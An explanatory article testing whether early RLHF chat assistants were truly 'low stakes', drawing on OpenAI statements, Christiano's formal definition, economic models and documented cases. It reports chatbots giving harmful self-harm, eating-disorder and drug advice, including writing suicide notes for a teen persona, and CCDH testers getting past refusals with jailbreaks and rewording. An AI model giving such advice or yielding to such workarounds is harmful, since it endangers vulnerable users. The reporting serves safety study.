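# Were the stakes low when the first RLHF chat assistants were released?

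## What was the argument for releasing chat assistants early?

A chat assistant is a computer program that holds a written conversation, answering questions and doing small tasks on almost any subject. The best known is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released to the public in November 2022. OpenAI trained it to give answers that people rate highly, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Google, Microsoft and Anthropic released similar assistants, now called Gemini, Copilot and Claude.

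OpenAI knew that ChatGPT made mistakes and said so on the day it was released. It defended the release partly on safety grounds, with what can be called the learn-while-weak argument. The argument was that developers can learn a lot from weak models' failures while those failures do little harm, so it is better to release models to the public early than to wait until they are strong enough to do serious damage. Over the next three years, families, doctors and researchers linked chatbots to dangerous health advice, suicides, delusions and emotional dependence, and rival companies rushed out their own products. The events of those years can be used to test the argument's central premise that little could go wrong.

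### How a language model becomes a chat assistant

Developers first train a language model to predict what comes next in a huge quantity of text, much of it from the internet. GPT-3, which OpenAI produced in 2020, was trained this way. It could do many things, but it did not reliably treat a question as a request. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), the OpenAI researcher Jan Leike gave the example of asking for an explanation of the Moon landing for a six-year-old. GPT-3 might respond with the theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it predicts how a random web page would continue. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 further trained on human feedback, gave one simple sentence about people who went to the Moon and sent back pictures.

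Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how they made that change. They hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good answers and trained GPT-3 to imitate those examples, using about 13,000 prompts in all. Then the model produced several answers to each prompt in a larger set of 33,000, and the contractors ranked them. The team used these rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and estimates, as a single number, how much the contractors would like that answer. Finally, the language model answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers without any human rating, and a learning algorithm adjusted the language model towards answers with higher scores.

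The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should rest only on a supplied text, InstructGPT models' answers contained made-up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The final training of the largest model took only about 1.6% as much computing as training GPT-3.

The method optimises for raters' approval, though, which is not the same as truth or benefit. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. They had told the contractors to reward humility, and suspected that this was partly why the model hedged even on simple questions. They wrote that perhaps the model's greatest limitation was that it usually followed instructions even when doing so could cause real-world harm. When told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic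 text than GPT-3 did.

ChatGPT applied the same method to conversations. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) said that human trainers had written dialogues, playing both the user and the assistant, and had then ranked alternative replies. OpenAI also listed several of ChatGPT's faults. It sometimes wrote plausible but wrong answers, which were hard to fix because the reinforcement learning had "no source of truth". It was wordy, partly because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more thorough. It also sometimes responded to harmful instructions.

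### From developers to the general public

OpenAI widened access over several years. The early dates come from OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) and *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). The date of ChatGPT's release comes from *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (HISTORY.com Editors, 2025).

- June 2020: OpenAI began giving developers and researchers access to its models through an API, a connection that lets them build a model into their own products.
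- January 2021: an early InstructGPT, trained on written examples alone, went to API users as a test version.
- 27 January 2022: InstructGPT became the default model on the API, in a version whose training differed slightly from the published method.
- 30 November 2022: ChatGPT, built on a newer series of models called GPT-3.5.
- March 2023: GPT-4, at first for paying ChatGPT users and selected developers.
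- May 2024: GPT-4o, which handled speech and images as well as text.

OpenAI released ChatGPT more widely from the start than its earlier models. In March 2022 it described a policy of starting with a small user base, testing new uses with a few customers, and capping how much text each customer could generate. GPT-3 and InstructGPT had both begun as private tests, and for most of that time developers had to join a waiting list. ChatGPT was free and open to the public from the start. In April 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it had 500 million users a week, according to The Singju Post's *Transcript of OpenAI's Sam Altman on the Future of AI* (2025). A failure that would have reached a few developers in 2020 could now reach a large part of the world's population, even though the underlying model was still "weak" in the sense that mattered to the argument.

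### The argument in five premises

OpenAI called its policy iterative deployment: releasing successive models to the public and using what it learns to make the next ones safer. It never published the reasoning as a numbered argument, but its statements contain the parts. Written out, they are:

1. Failures show themselves when people use a model.
2. Weak models cannot do much damage.
3. Developers correct the failures quickly.
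4. The lessons carry over to stronger models.
5. Developers need to release a model to get those lessons.

Someone who doubts that release is necessary can accept every other claim on the list and still conclude that OpenAI should have kept ChatGPT limited to a few thousand volunteers for another year.

OpenAI's best evidence that real-world use reveals failures came from its API. The company had expected people to misuse GPT-3 mainly for political disinformation. It stopped hundreds of bad actors, but their aims were much more varied and included sending spam for dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies. OpenAI had also limited the length of the model's output because it thought propagandists would want long articles. A pilot study showed that the limits had little effect on rule-breaking, and OpenAI came to think that short posts might be the greater danger. It wrote that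 it "couldn't have gained" these insights "without the experience of real-world deployment."

That is a fair case for contact with real users but a weaker one for a mass release, since the lesson about text length came from a pilot and the company had kept a waiting list for most of the period. The evidence is also mostly about misuse, where users deliberately break the company's rules and the company looks for violations. A person who takes bad medical advice in good faith may never find out that it was bad, and would then have no reason to report it. OpenAI did ask ChatGPT's first users for examples of harm under ordinary, non-hostile conditions, and for problems "that we are not already aware of", through a feedback form and a contest with prizes of up to $500 in API credits. But users could report only the problems they noticed.

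Before ChatGPT, OpenAI had a mixed record of correcting problems quickly, by its own account. The ChatGPT launch post promised regular updates to the model, but eight months earlier OpenAI had admitted that it took longer to deal with some kinds of misuse because it had no clear policy on them. Delays matter more as the number of users grows, because more people encounter a fault before it is fixed.

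OpenAI had an example of lessons carrying over from one release to the next. It credited experience with GPT-3 and with Codex, a model that writes computer code, for some of the safeguards in ChatGPT, and it expected lessons from ChatGPT to help in the same way with "more capable systems". Ouyang and colleagues were more careful. They defended working on the models of the day because this gave a clear feedback loop about what works and what does not, which they believed was essential. But they conceded that the approach does not directly address problems that arise only with systems more capable than people.

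The 2022 posts offered no comparable evidence for the premise that weak models cannot do much damage. OpenAI described InstructGPT as "far from fully aligned or fully safe". The premise rested on a comparison with the far more powerful systems the company expected to build later.

### "While the stakes are relatively low"

In February 2023, OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI systems generally smarter than humans. The company wanted to release less powerful systems first, so that nobody would have only one chance to get things right. The essay argued that a gradual transition would give institutions time to adapt and regulate, and would let people collectively "figure out what they want while the stakes are relatively low." OpenAI called for "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration."

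The phrase originally referred to society. The people learning were voters, lawmakers and institutions as much as engineers, and the stakes were matters such as bias, job losses and what AI systems should be allowed to do. The essay did not discuss how a single conversation might affect a user.

OpenAI also wrote that it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and harms shifted. The possible harms it listed included empowering malicious actors, social and economic disruption, and "accelerating an unsafe race". So within three months of ChatGPT's launch, the company had recognised that release could increase the danger through its effect on competitors. It gave no measure that outsiders could use to tell whether the balance had shifted.

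Later that year, Mądry (2023) took the argument to the US Senate in *Statement of Aleksander Mądry*, telling senators that iterative deployment had "driven much of our understanding of AI safety". Mądry led OpenAI's Preparedness team, which worked on catastrophic harm, meaning harm on the scale of a society or of humanity. Its first priorities were individualised persuasion, cybersecurity, the ability of models to act autonomously, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. He mentioned bias, false statements and misuse as work that went on alongside. The team's priorities did not include a chatbot's effect on a user in distress.

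Altman repeated the phrase at the TED conference on 11 April 2025. His interviewer, Chris Anderson, had objected that a good safety record proves little when the technology's power is growing exponentially. Altman agreed that the stakes rise, and said that people learn to build safe systems by deploying them and "getting feedback while the stakes are relatively low" (transcript by The Singju Post). Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who had been talking to ChatGPT for months, died by suicide the same day. His father quoted the line to a Senate subcommittee that September and asked, "Low stakes for who?" (Raine, 2025, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*).

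Matthew Raine is suing OpenAI, and what caused his son's death is a matter for the evidence in that case. His question does not depend on the outcome. Altman was comparing today's models with future ones, so the stakes can be low in his sense and still be as high as possible for a family, which judges a product by what it did to them.

### Release as a safety measure

OpenAI later gave the argument a stronger theoretical basis. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), the company explained that it used to imagine AGI arriving at a single moment, when systems that solved toy problems would suddenly become able to change the world. On that view, it makes sense to practice for that moment by treating each current model with more caution than its abilities seem to require. OpenAI had done this in 2019, when it at first withheld GPT-2, a predecessor of GPT-3, because it feared malicious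 use.

OpenAI had come to see AGI as one point in a continuous series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, if each model differs only moderately from the last, the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety." OpenAI called the release of ChatGPT a Rorschach test for the field, because whether people saw a setback for safety or a chance to learn depended on whether they expected a sudden jump or continuous progress.

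If continuity holds, it is a good reason to expect lessons from one model to carry over to the next, but not to think that any given step is harmless or that fixes will arrive in time. OpenAI did not take it for granted that lessons would carry over. It described insights from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for future ones, and acknowledged that some future models might be too risky for general release and might go only to trusted users or into closed settings.

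OpenAI has kept to the policy. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, called the old worry about GPT-2 misplaced and iterative deployment "one of the most important things we've figured out". He also distinguished minimising "local harms" from preventing catastrophic ones, which the February 2023 essay had not done. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that by November 2026 staff at both companies feared some of their unreleased models were too dangerous to release. The argument for early release depends on learning from models that are still weak, so if those staff are right, it may soon no longer apply.

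### Christiano's defence of RLHF research

Paul Christiano, who helped to develop RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and early 2021, made a related case in January 2023. *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023) defended the decision to do research on the method, not the decision to release a product such as ChatGPT to the public.

He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people rate its actions and train it towards the ones they rated highly. He expected simple versions of this to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to judge and because a capable system might behave well only until it could get away with something else. But he thought researchers could not study these deeper problems convincingly until someone had built the basic version. Then they could observe how it failed instead of arguing about it. More ambitious proposals, such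 as having AI systems debate each other before a human judge, also used many of the same parts.

Christiano responded to the objection that RLHF brings dangerous systems closer by making AI more useful and profitable. He said that the method had little effect on profits at the time, that imitating good examples worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it was profitable. He also argued that holding it back would have left people underestimating what the models could do, leading to a more abrupt shock later. Another objection was that RLHF hides problems by training away their symptoms. He replied that researchers could still train models without it, and that developers without RLHF would have found cruder ways to hide the same faults.

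Some unconvinced readers cited ChatGPT as proof that RLHF had removed an obstacle to commercial success. In the comments on the post, Christiano attributed ChatGPT's impact more to its chat format, its easy access and the public's ignorance of how far language models had already come than to RLHF. He disputed one reader's estimate of how much investment it had caused, but thought it reasonable to regard the release as "a really destructive decision by OpenAI".

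His position therefore supports part of the learn-while-weak argument and does not address the rest. He gave reasons to think that work on weak models teaches something about strong ones, but he did not claim that learning this required millions of users, or that those users were safe. He also expected most of the effective safety work to come later, with systems much closer to being dangerous, which makes the early models more a starting point than the main source of lessons.

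The premises need to be tested against different evidence. "Low stakes" first needs a definition, and Christiano has given a formal one. Whether weak models could do much damage can then be checked against the record on health and self-harm advice, deaths and delusions, and false information. Emotional dependence can build up slowly and in private, so it is also a test of whether failures become visible in use. The dates when developers added safeguards will show how quickly they corrected problems. Whether the lessons carry over depends partly on whether the harms came from RLHF or from the products around it, and partly on whether everyday harms reveal anything about catastrophe. Whether release was necessary depends on what smaller trials and laboratory tests could have found. OpenAI made an exception for an unsafe race, and whether that exception applied depends on what OpenAI's rivals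 did after November 2022.

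## What does "low stakes" mean, and how can it be tested?

OpenAI used the phrase "low stakes" without defining it. In an interview after ChatGPT's release, Altman applied it to cheating in schools and other social changes the product was causing. He said it was better to start on these "where the stakes are still relatively low" than to wait a few years and give society no time to adapt (*Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety*). As in the company's 2023 essay, he was comparing the present with a more dangerous future, next to which almost any harm looks small. Testing the claim requires deciding which harms count and what to compare them with.

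It could mean at least four things:

- No catastrophe is possible. Whatever the model does, society survives and can recover.
- No small set of replies matters much. The developer can afford some bad answers because only average behaviour is important.
- The total everyday harm is small. All the deaths, injuries and losses together come to an amount that people would accept from a product of this kind.
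- The harm is small compared with what people learn from it. The lessons prevent more damage later than the release causes now.

The same record can count as low stakes in one of these senses but not in another. For example, a chatbot might tell one person the wrong dose of a medicine, killing them, and do no other harm all year. The stakes would be low in the sense that there was no catastrophe, and also in the sense that one death is a small total for a product with hundreds of millions of users. They would be high in the sense that a single reply killed someone. And if a pharmacist could have found the fault in an afternoon of testing, the lesson would not justify the death.

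If a chatbot left a hundred million people slightly worse informed about their health, no single reply would matter much, but the total harm could be large. The developer would learn nothing from that harm if nobody noticed it.

### Where everyday harm ends and catastrophe begins

Lawmakers have set very different thresholds for these words. *California SB 53* (2025), which covers the largest AI developers, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a chemical or biological weapon, so sixty deaths after sixty separate conversations would not meet the definition.

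Under the European Union's AI Act, by contrast, a single death is a "serious incident" even if the AI system led to it only indirectly (DLA Piper, 2025). The Act's main reporting duty applies to systems classed as high-risk, which many chatbots are not. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must separately report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*.

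California's definition is aimed at rare disasters, while the European one is meant to bring faults to regulators' attention. A developer could therefore have no catastrophes by California's standard and dozens of serious incidents by Europe's.

### Christiano's definition

Christiano defined "low stakes" in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He called a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the AI's decisions, and care only about its average behaviour over long periods. This also requires that AI systems cannot seize control or corrupt their own training before anyone has time to retrain them. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues restated the definition in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) and used it to argue that a particular AI system could be safe.

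The formal version has four parts:

1. The AI receives a series of inputs, x[1], x[2] and so on up to x[T], and produces an output for each, y[1] to y[T]. For a chatbot, an input is the conversation so far and an output is the next reply. T is the total number of replies.
2. Each possible reply has a value, which is how well things can be expected to go if the AI gives that reply and then behaves perfectly ever after. The Greek letter ρ (rho) stands for the largest difference in value that the choice of one reply can make.
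3. Retraining takes time. The delay, k, is the number of steps between a reply and the first reply from a model that has learned from it.
4. The goal is for the AI's total value over all T replies to stay within O(ρk√T) of what a perfectly aligned model would achieve. The O means "at most some fixed multiple of".

The product ρk is roughly the most damage the AI can do before retraining takes effect. Christiano noted that the bound is meaningful only when ρk is small compared with the total value at stake. Because the permitted loss grows with the square root of the number of replies, a hundredfold increase in replies raises it only tenfold, and the permitted loss per reply falls to a tenth of what it was.

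Under these conditions, a developer who can score replies well can rely on retraining to handle situations unlike anything in the training data, which would normally be a separate concern. The model may do badly when users start asking new kinds of questions, but the developer trains it on those questions and it adapts. The losses in the meantime are small by assumption.

We can see why by starting with a history in which every reply is perfect, then replacing the replies one at a time, in order, with those the AI really gave. Each replacement adds the shortfall of one reply, so the total loss is the sum of these shortfalls, which are exactly what training tries to reduce. Mathematicians can prove that repeated retraining keeps the sum within a bound of this form if the training problem is convex (roughly, shaped like a bowl, so that every downhill path leads to the bottom).

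Training a neural network is not a convex problem. Christiano did not prove that something similar holds there, but he thought it reasonable to expect, partly because failing to find the best solution would hold back an aligned model as much as a misaligned one. His argument also assumed a perfect measure of each reply's value, which he conceded nobody can have because some consequences become known only years later.

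That concession matters for RLHF because RLHF rewards what raters like. If raters prefer a reassuring answer to an accurate one, more training makes the fault worse.

Christiano offered the low-stakes setting as a simplified research problem, so that researchers could look for a good training objective without also having to prevent sudden disasters. He didn't claim that any product met its conditions, and he warned that things could still go badly wrong through many small decisions that people failed to understand.

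Buhl and colleagues thought one setting might qualify as low stakes. An AI agent does research in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours at a time before its developers reset the datacentre. The training process checks every answer and updates the model every k steps. ChatGPT works under much looser conditions. It talks to the public, and *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI staff and academic economists, reports that OpenAI makes only "occasional updates" to the model and its standing instructions.

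### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the quantities interact. Suppose a chatbot sends 1 billion replies a day, and one in every 100 million contributes to a severe harm, such as a death or a serious injury. That makes 10 severe harms a day. If the developer takes 30 days to fix the fault, there are 300 severe harms in that time. If it takes 4 days, there are 40.

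The model is equally weak in both cases and only the developer's speed differs, so a weak model alone is not enough to keep the stakes low. The calculation is also optimistic, because it assumes that the first fix works completely and that retraining starts as soon as the fault appears. In practice, someone first has to notice the problem, recognise it as a fault and decide to act.

Because k is measured in replies rather than days, it rises with the number of users even if the developer works just as fast. Chatterji and colleagues reported that people sent ChatGPT about 451 million messages a day in June 2024 and 2,627 million a day in June 2025, not counting business accounts. Assuming one reply to each message, a 30-day delay would have covered 13.5 billion replies at the 2024 rate and 79 billion at the 2025 rate. At the invented rate of harm, the number of severe harms would have risen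 from 135 to 788. To keep k constant over that year, OpenAI would have had to cut a 30-day delay to about five days.

OpenAI has kept growing, and in July 2026 it reported more than 1 billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026).

### Why the worst case says little about a chatbot

Christiano's formula gives an absurd result with the invented numbers. If a single reply can contribute to a death, ρ is at least the loss of one life. With a 30-day delay, k is 30 billion, so ρk is at least 30 billion lives, more than three times the number of people alive. The full bound multiplies this by the square root of T.

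A limit that high doesn't help anyone decide whether to release a product. It is 100 million times the 300 severe harms in the example because the formula treats every reply as though it could be the worst possible one, and has no term for how often bad replies occur. That is sensible for a system that might be working against its developers and choosing when to cause harm, but for a chatbot that occasionally gives terrible advice, what matters is how often it does so.

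Buhl and colleagues added such a term. They set a maximum error rate and ask whether the system could cause an unacceptable outcome while staying below it. The answer depends on how many bad actions that outcome would take. The collapse of a society might take a very large number, but a user's death could take one reply or one long conversation, in which case no error rate above zero is low enough to rule it out.

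So by the formal standard, a public chatbot that can contribute to a death is not low-stakes. But this is very little evidence of how much harm a particular chatbot did, which we can establish only by counting the harms.

### When is harm a fair price for learning?

Defenders of early release can accept that it led to some deaths and still argue that the lessons learned from it prevented more deaths. Economists have modelled the choice, and their answers depend on how people learn and whether they can change course.

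Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, considered a planner who decides how widely people should use AI over two periods, without knowing whether it is harmful. The planner can learn about harm only from use, and any harm is certain to show if everybody uses the technology. The planner can stop its use after the first period.

In an invented example, AI brings a benefit of 1 unit in each period and, if it is harmful, damage of 2 units, and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. A planner who ignored the value of learning would adopt AI only if the chance of harm was below 50%. Taking learning into account raises that limit to about 66%, because a planner who sees harm in the first period can stop using AI in the second. But if adoption cannot be reversed, full adoption is best only when the chance of harm is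 below about 34%.

The model therefore supports the learn-while-weak argument when developers can undo their actions. It also assumes that if no one reports harm, there is none. When users don't notice a harm, wider use increases the damage without helping developers learn more.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) reaches a more cautious conclusion: the best policy is to adopt a new technology slowly at first and faster later. Its model assumes that society learns about the risks over time, however many people use the technology. In the model, companies also adopt inefficiently when they do not bear all the damage. This problem applies to chatbots, because the developer gets the lessons and the revenue while much of the harm falls on users.

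Gans attributed his disagreement with them mainly to different assumptions about learning. In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, he called for more small-scale experiments to identify harms while it was still possible to limit the damage, so he was not arguing that every product should go to everyone at once.

Lessons can also lose their value. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models when to pause AI development for safety research, weighing the future hazard that the research removes against the hazard people face during the research. In one version, half of the existing safety knowledge survives each unit of growth in AI capability, so only an eighth is left after three units. Learning early is best in a scenario where research is equally productive at every stage and all its results carry over. Otherwise, waiting may be better, because stronger models can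 make the research more productive and later findings have less time to go out of date. The paper is about pauses rather than product launches, but it shows why an early lesson's value depends on how well it carries over to later systems.

### What evidence would settle it?

Each meaning of "low stakes" calls for different evidence.

| Meaning | What to look at |
|---|---|
| No catastrophe is possible | Severity of the worst thing the model could do; reversibility |
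| No small set of replies matters much | Severity of the worst single conversation; correction delay, counted in replies |
| The total everyday harm is small | Frequency and severity together; correction delay |
| The harm is small compared with what people learn | Counterfactual, for both the harms and the lessons; reversibility |

Severity is the easiest to establish from individual cases. If full chat logs and medical or court records show that a chatbot contributed to even one death, then the harm to a user can be fatal. But such cases can't show whether a catastrophe was possible, however many there are. Three years without a catastrophe don't settle this either, because the developers may have been lucky. Tests of what the models could do are better evidence of whether one was possible.

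Frequency is much harder to estimate, because news reports and lawsuits supply cases without the number of conversations they came from. Developers know how many replies they checked in their own tests, but they check too few to measure rare harms. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, pointed out that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. At the invented rate of one severe harm per 100 million replies, a trial of 10,000 replies would have only one chance in 10,000 of including one. A developer would have to check about 300 million replies and find no severe harm to be 95% confident that the true rate was lower.

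An experiment by Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, shows how much a small test can miss. They gave five fairly small, safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, such as how to trick people into revealing their bank details. With one answer per request, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the figure rose from 1% to 27%. A model can therefore refuse a request once and comply with the same request later. These percentages don't measure how often a chatbot fails someone who asks an innocent question, because the requests were all for help with wrongdoing.

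Better statistics can narrow the gap. Jones and colleagues found they could forecast rare failures by measuring how close a model came to failing on each test query. They used 900 queries to predict the risk across 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. That is useful for planning, but with an error that large, a forecast of 30 severe harms could mean 300.

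Measuring the correction delay requires knowing when a fault first affected users, when the developer learned of it and when a working fix reached everyone. Multiplying the delay in days by the number of replies per day gives the number of replies the assistant sent in that time. A promise to fix something, or a fix that fails in long conversations, doesn't end the delay.

Reversibility has to be judged separately for the product and for the people affected. A company can quickly withdraw a model, but it cannot reverse a user's death, and habits may outlast the product that formed them. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, modelled a population whose skills improve with practice and fade when people rely on AI. In the model, a temporary attraction, such as a period of low prices, could leave the whole population dependent on AI after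 it ended, because people had lost the skills they would need to go back. This mathematical result still needs to be checked against real users, but it describes one way a release could be hard to reverse even if no single conversation did serious harm.

The counterfactual requires comparing what happened to users with what would have happened to them without the chatbot. Among hundreds of millions of people, some will die by suicide or become delusional whatever software they use, so a count of users who came to harm will include some whom the chatbot did not harm. Without it, some users might have found worse advice on a website, and others might have called a doctor. The counterfactual also requires comparing what developers learned from the release with what they could have learned from a smaller one. If a trial with a few thousand volunteers would have revealed the same fault, the additional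 harm from releasing the product to everyone was not necessary to discover it.

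## What harmful health and self-harm advice did early assistants give?

Within four months of ChatGPT's release, a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's technology had given dangerous advice to adults posing as children. More failures followed, and by 2025 researchers had collected thousands of replies to questions about suicide, drugs and eating disorders. These replies are the first evidence for testing the premise that weak models cannot do much damage. They are much better evidence of how bad a single reply could be than of how often users received a bad one.

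### My AI and Tessa

Snap, which owns Snapchat, launched My AI in February 2023. Papachristou (2023), in *Snapchat is getting into the AI game with an OpenAI/GPT-powered chatbot*, reported that the chatbot would appear at the top of the app's chat tab, so that users could talk to it as they would to friends. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists My AI as powered by ChatGPT. The underlying model had therefore almost certainly been trained with RLHF, although Snap gave the chatbot its own tone.

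Soon after My AI launched, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, an American campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old girl. My AI gave her advice on lying to her parents about a romantic trip with an older man and on covering up evidence of abuse. The Washington Post ran a similar test, posing as a 15-year-old. According to Fast Company Middle East, My AI gave tips on hiding the smell of alcohol and cannabis, though it added that using them might be illegal.

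Only Snapchat's roughly 2 million paying subscribers could use My AI at that point, according to a thread by the technology critic Tristan Harris preserved in the AI Incident Database. Harris argued that fixing these particular replies would not be enough, because nobody can screen for every conversation a 13-year-old might have. If that is right, a developer learns less from each correction than the learn-while-weak argument assumes. But an adult chose the questions in both tests, and neither test identified a real child who had received such advice.

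The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, offered a chatbot called Tessa to people worried about eating and body image. Tessa's designers had written every reply in advance to prevent surprises. One of them told NPR, in a report carried by Michigan Public (2023), that they knew AI "isn't ready for this population". In 2022 Cass, the company that ran the chatbot, added a feature that used generative AI to compose new replies. Cass's chief executive said NEDA's contract covered the change. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that Cass never told the charity about it and that NEDA would not have approved.

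In May 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) announced plans to replace its human helpline staff with a chatbot called Tessa. Less than a week later it took Tessa offline because the chatbot might have given harmful information, according to Morris (2023), *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot*. Some testers had received weight-loss advice, which can make an eating disorder worse. NEDA blamed "bad actors" for tricking the chatbot, according to TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice*. But Gizmodo reported that a psychologist who tried Tessa got language similar to what the first user to complain had received.

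Cass described the new feature only as generative AI, so it is unclear whether RLHF contributed to this failure. About 2,500 people had used Tessa, but outsiders could not tell how many of them had received the harmful replies. NEDA acted within two days of hearing about the problem, but at least four months after Cass had changed the software.

### Eating-disorder questions in 2023

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which campaigns for regulation of technology companies, ran a more systematic test that June. For *AI and Eating Disorders* (2023), its researchers wrote 20 prompts based on research and on posts in eating-disorder forums. They gave each prompt once to ChatGPT, My AI and Google's Bard (later renamed Gemini). Then they repeated the prompts with "jailbreaks", wordings known to get around a chatbot's safety features.

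| Chatbot | Harmful replies to 20 plain prompts | Harmful replies to 20 prompts with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 4 | 20 |
| Bard | 10 | 8 |
| My AI | 0 | 12 |

Overall, 23% of replies to plain prompts and 67% of replies to jailbroken prompts were harmful. My AI, which had failed badly in March, refused every plain prompt. Snap or OpenAI may have improved it by then, or it may have been better at recognizing a blunt question about eating disorders than a child's story about an older man.

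Of the harmful replies, 94% also warned that the content might be dangerous and advised the user to see a professional. These warnings may do little to protect someone who is already ill and has just received the instructions they asked for.

The test used only 20 prompts. Even if they were a random sample of such questions, four failures would be compatible with a true failure rate for ChatGPT of about 6% to 44%. Outside the test, CCDH found that members of an eating-disorder forum with more than 500,000 users were using AI tools to write extreme diet plans, and one had posted a plan from ChatGPT. These people wanted the harmful content, so they were unlikely to report it to OpenAI as a fault.

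### A case of bromide poisoning

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, August 2025) describes an AI user who developed bromide poisoning. The 60-year-old man, who had no psychiatric history, came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He became more paranoid, began to hallucinate and tried to escape, and the hospital detained him for psychiatric treatment. His bromide level was more than 200 times the top of the normal range. He recovered over a three-week stay.

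The man had read that table salt (sodium chloride) was bad for him and decided to cut out chloride as a personal experiment. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced his salt with sodium bromide for three months. He said he had read on ChatGPT that bromide could be swapped for chloride. The clinicians thought the reply had probably concerned other uses, such as cleaning.

They inferred from the timing that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0, both of which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. They did not have his conversation, so nobody can be sure what ChatGPT told him. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, it included bromide in its answer. It said that context mattered, but it gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know.

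That retest makes the man's account plausible without confirming it. He also played a large part in what happened, since he had studied nutrition at college, thought up the experiment and bought the chemical online. But a pharmacist is unlikely to have let him leave thinking he could eat it. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that OpenAI responded by pointing to its terms, under which its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition.

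The case came to light because the man became ill enough to need hospital care and his doctors worked out what he had been eating. He also had tiredness, acne and poor sleep. If he had stopped eating it when those were his only symptoms, he might never have connected them with ChatGPT, and OpenAI would have had nothing to learn from.

### ChatGPT and three invented teenagers

CCDH tested ChatGPT again in July 2025, when it ran on GPT-4o. For *Fake Friend* (2025), researchers opened three accounts as 13-year-olds. One persona was depressed and suicidal, another was fixated on losing weight, and the third wanted to impress friends with alcohol and drugs. The researchers wrote 20 prompts for each persona and talked to ChatGPT for up to two hours per account, taking up some of its suggestions. They judged a reply harmful if it could lead to injury or unsafe behaviour.

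ChatGPT gave harmful replies to 45 of the 60 prompts. Some came within two minutes, and after just over an hour it had written suicide notes for the depressed girl. When it refused, the researchers could often get an answer by simply rewording the prompt.

O'Brien and Ortutay (2025), in *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*, reported that the Associated Press had reviewed more than three hours of these conversations. ChatGPT typically warned against the risky behaviour and often supplied helpful information such as a crisis line, but then gave detailed, personalised plans. OpenAI did not directly address the findings, but said it was still working on how ChatGPT could recognise and respond to sensitive situations.

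CCDH then sent each of the 60 prompts to the model 20 times through OpenAI's API. CCDH classed 638 of the 1,200 replies (53%) as harmful. The rate was highest for the eating-disorder prompts, at 66%, according to Altiorem's *Fake friend*. Nearly half of the harmful replies also included an offer to continue, such as a suggested follow-up.

The failures were very consistent. For 24 of the 60 prompts, the model gave no harmful reply in 20 attempts. All 638 harmful replies came from the other 36 prompts, an average of about 18 in every 20 attempts. Anyone who asked one of those 36 questions a few times would almost certainly have received a harmful reply.

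### What invented personas can show

A persona test can show how reliably a product gives a certain kind of reply to a certain kind of request. It can also expose missing safeguards. CCDH's researchers showed that ChatGPT accepted any date of birth that made the user 13 or older and never checked for a parent's consent, which is also true when the user is a real child.

The 53% figure doesn't show how often ChatGPT harmed teenagers, because CCDH chose prompts it expected to be dangerous, and a real 13-year-old mostly asks about other things. The bulk test also sent the prompts on their own, without the teenagers' accounts, so it could not measure how ChatGPT responded when there were signs that the user was a child. In the conversations, the researchers continued after refusals and steered towards new harmful content, which would raise the rate. The figure also depends on a broad definition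 of harm, and the labels came from an advocacy group with an interest in finding harm, although a second researcher checked them.

Real users could also fare worse than the personas, because they may talk to a chatbot for months and believe what it tells them. Researchers cannot ethically test this by asking suicidal children to request dangerous information. They can use invented personas to find failures, but counting failures requires records of real conversations, which developers have and outsiders mostly do not.

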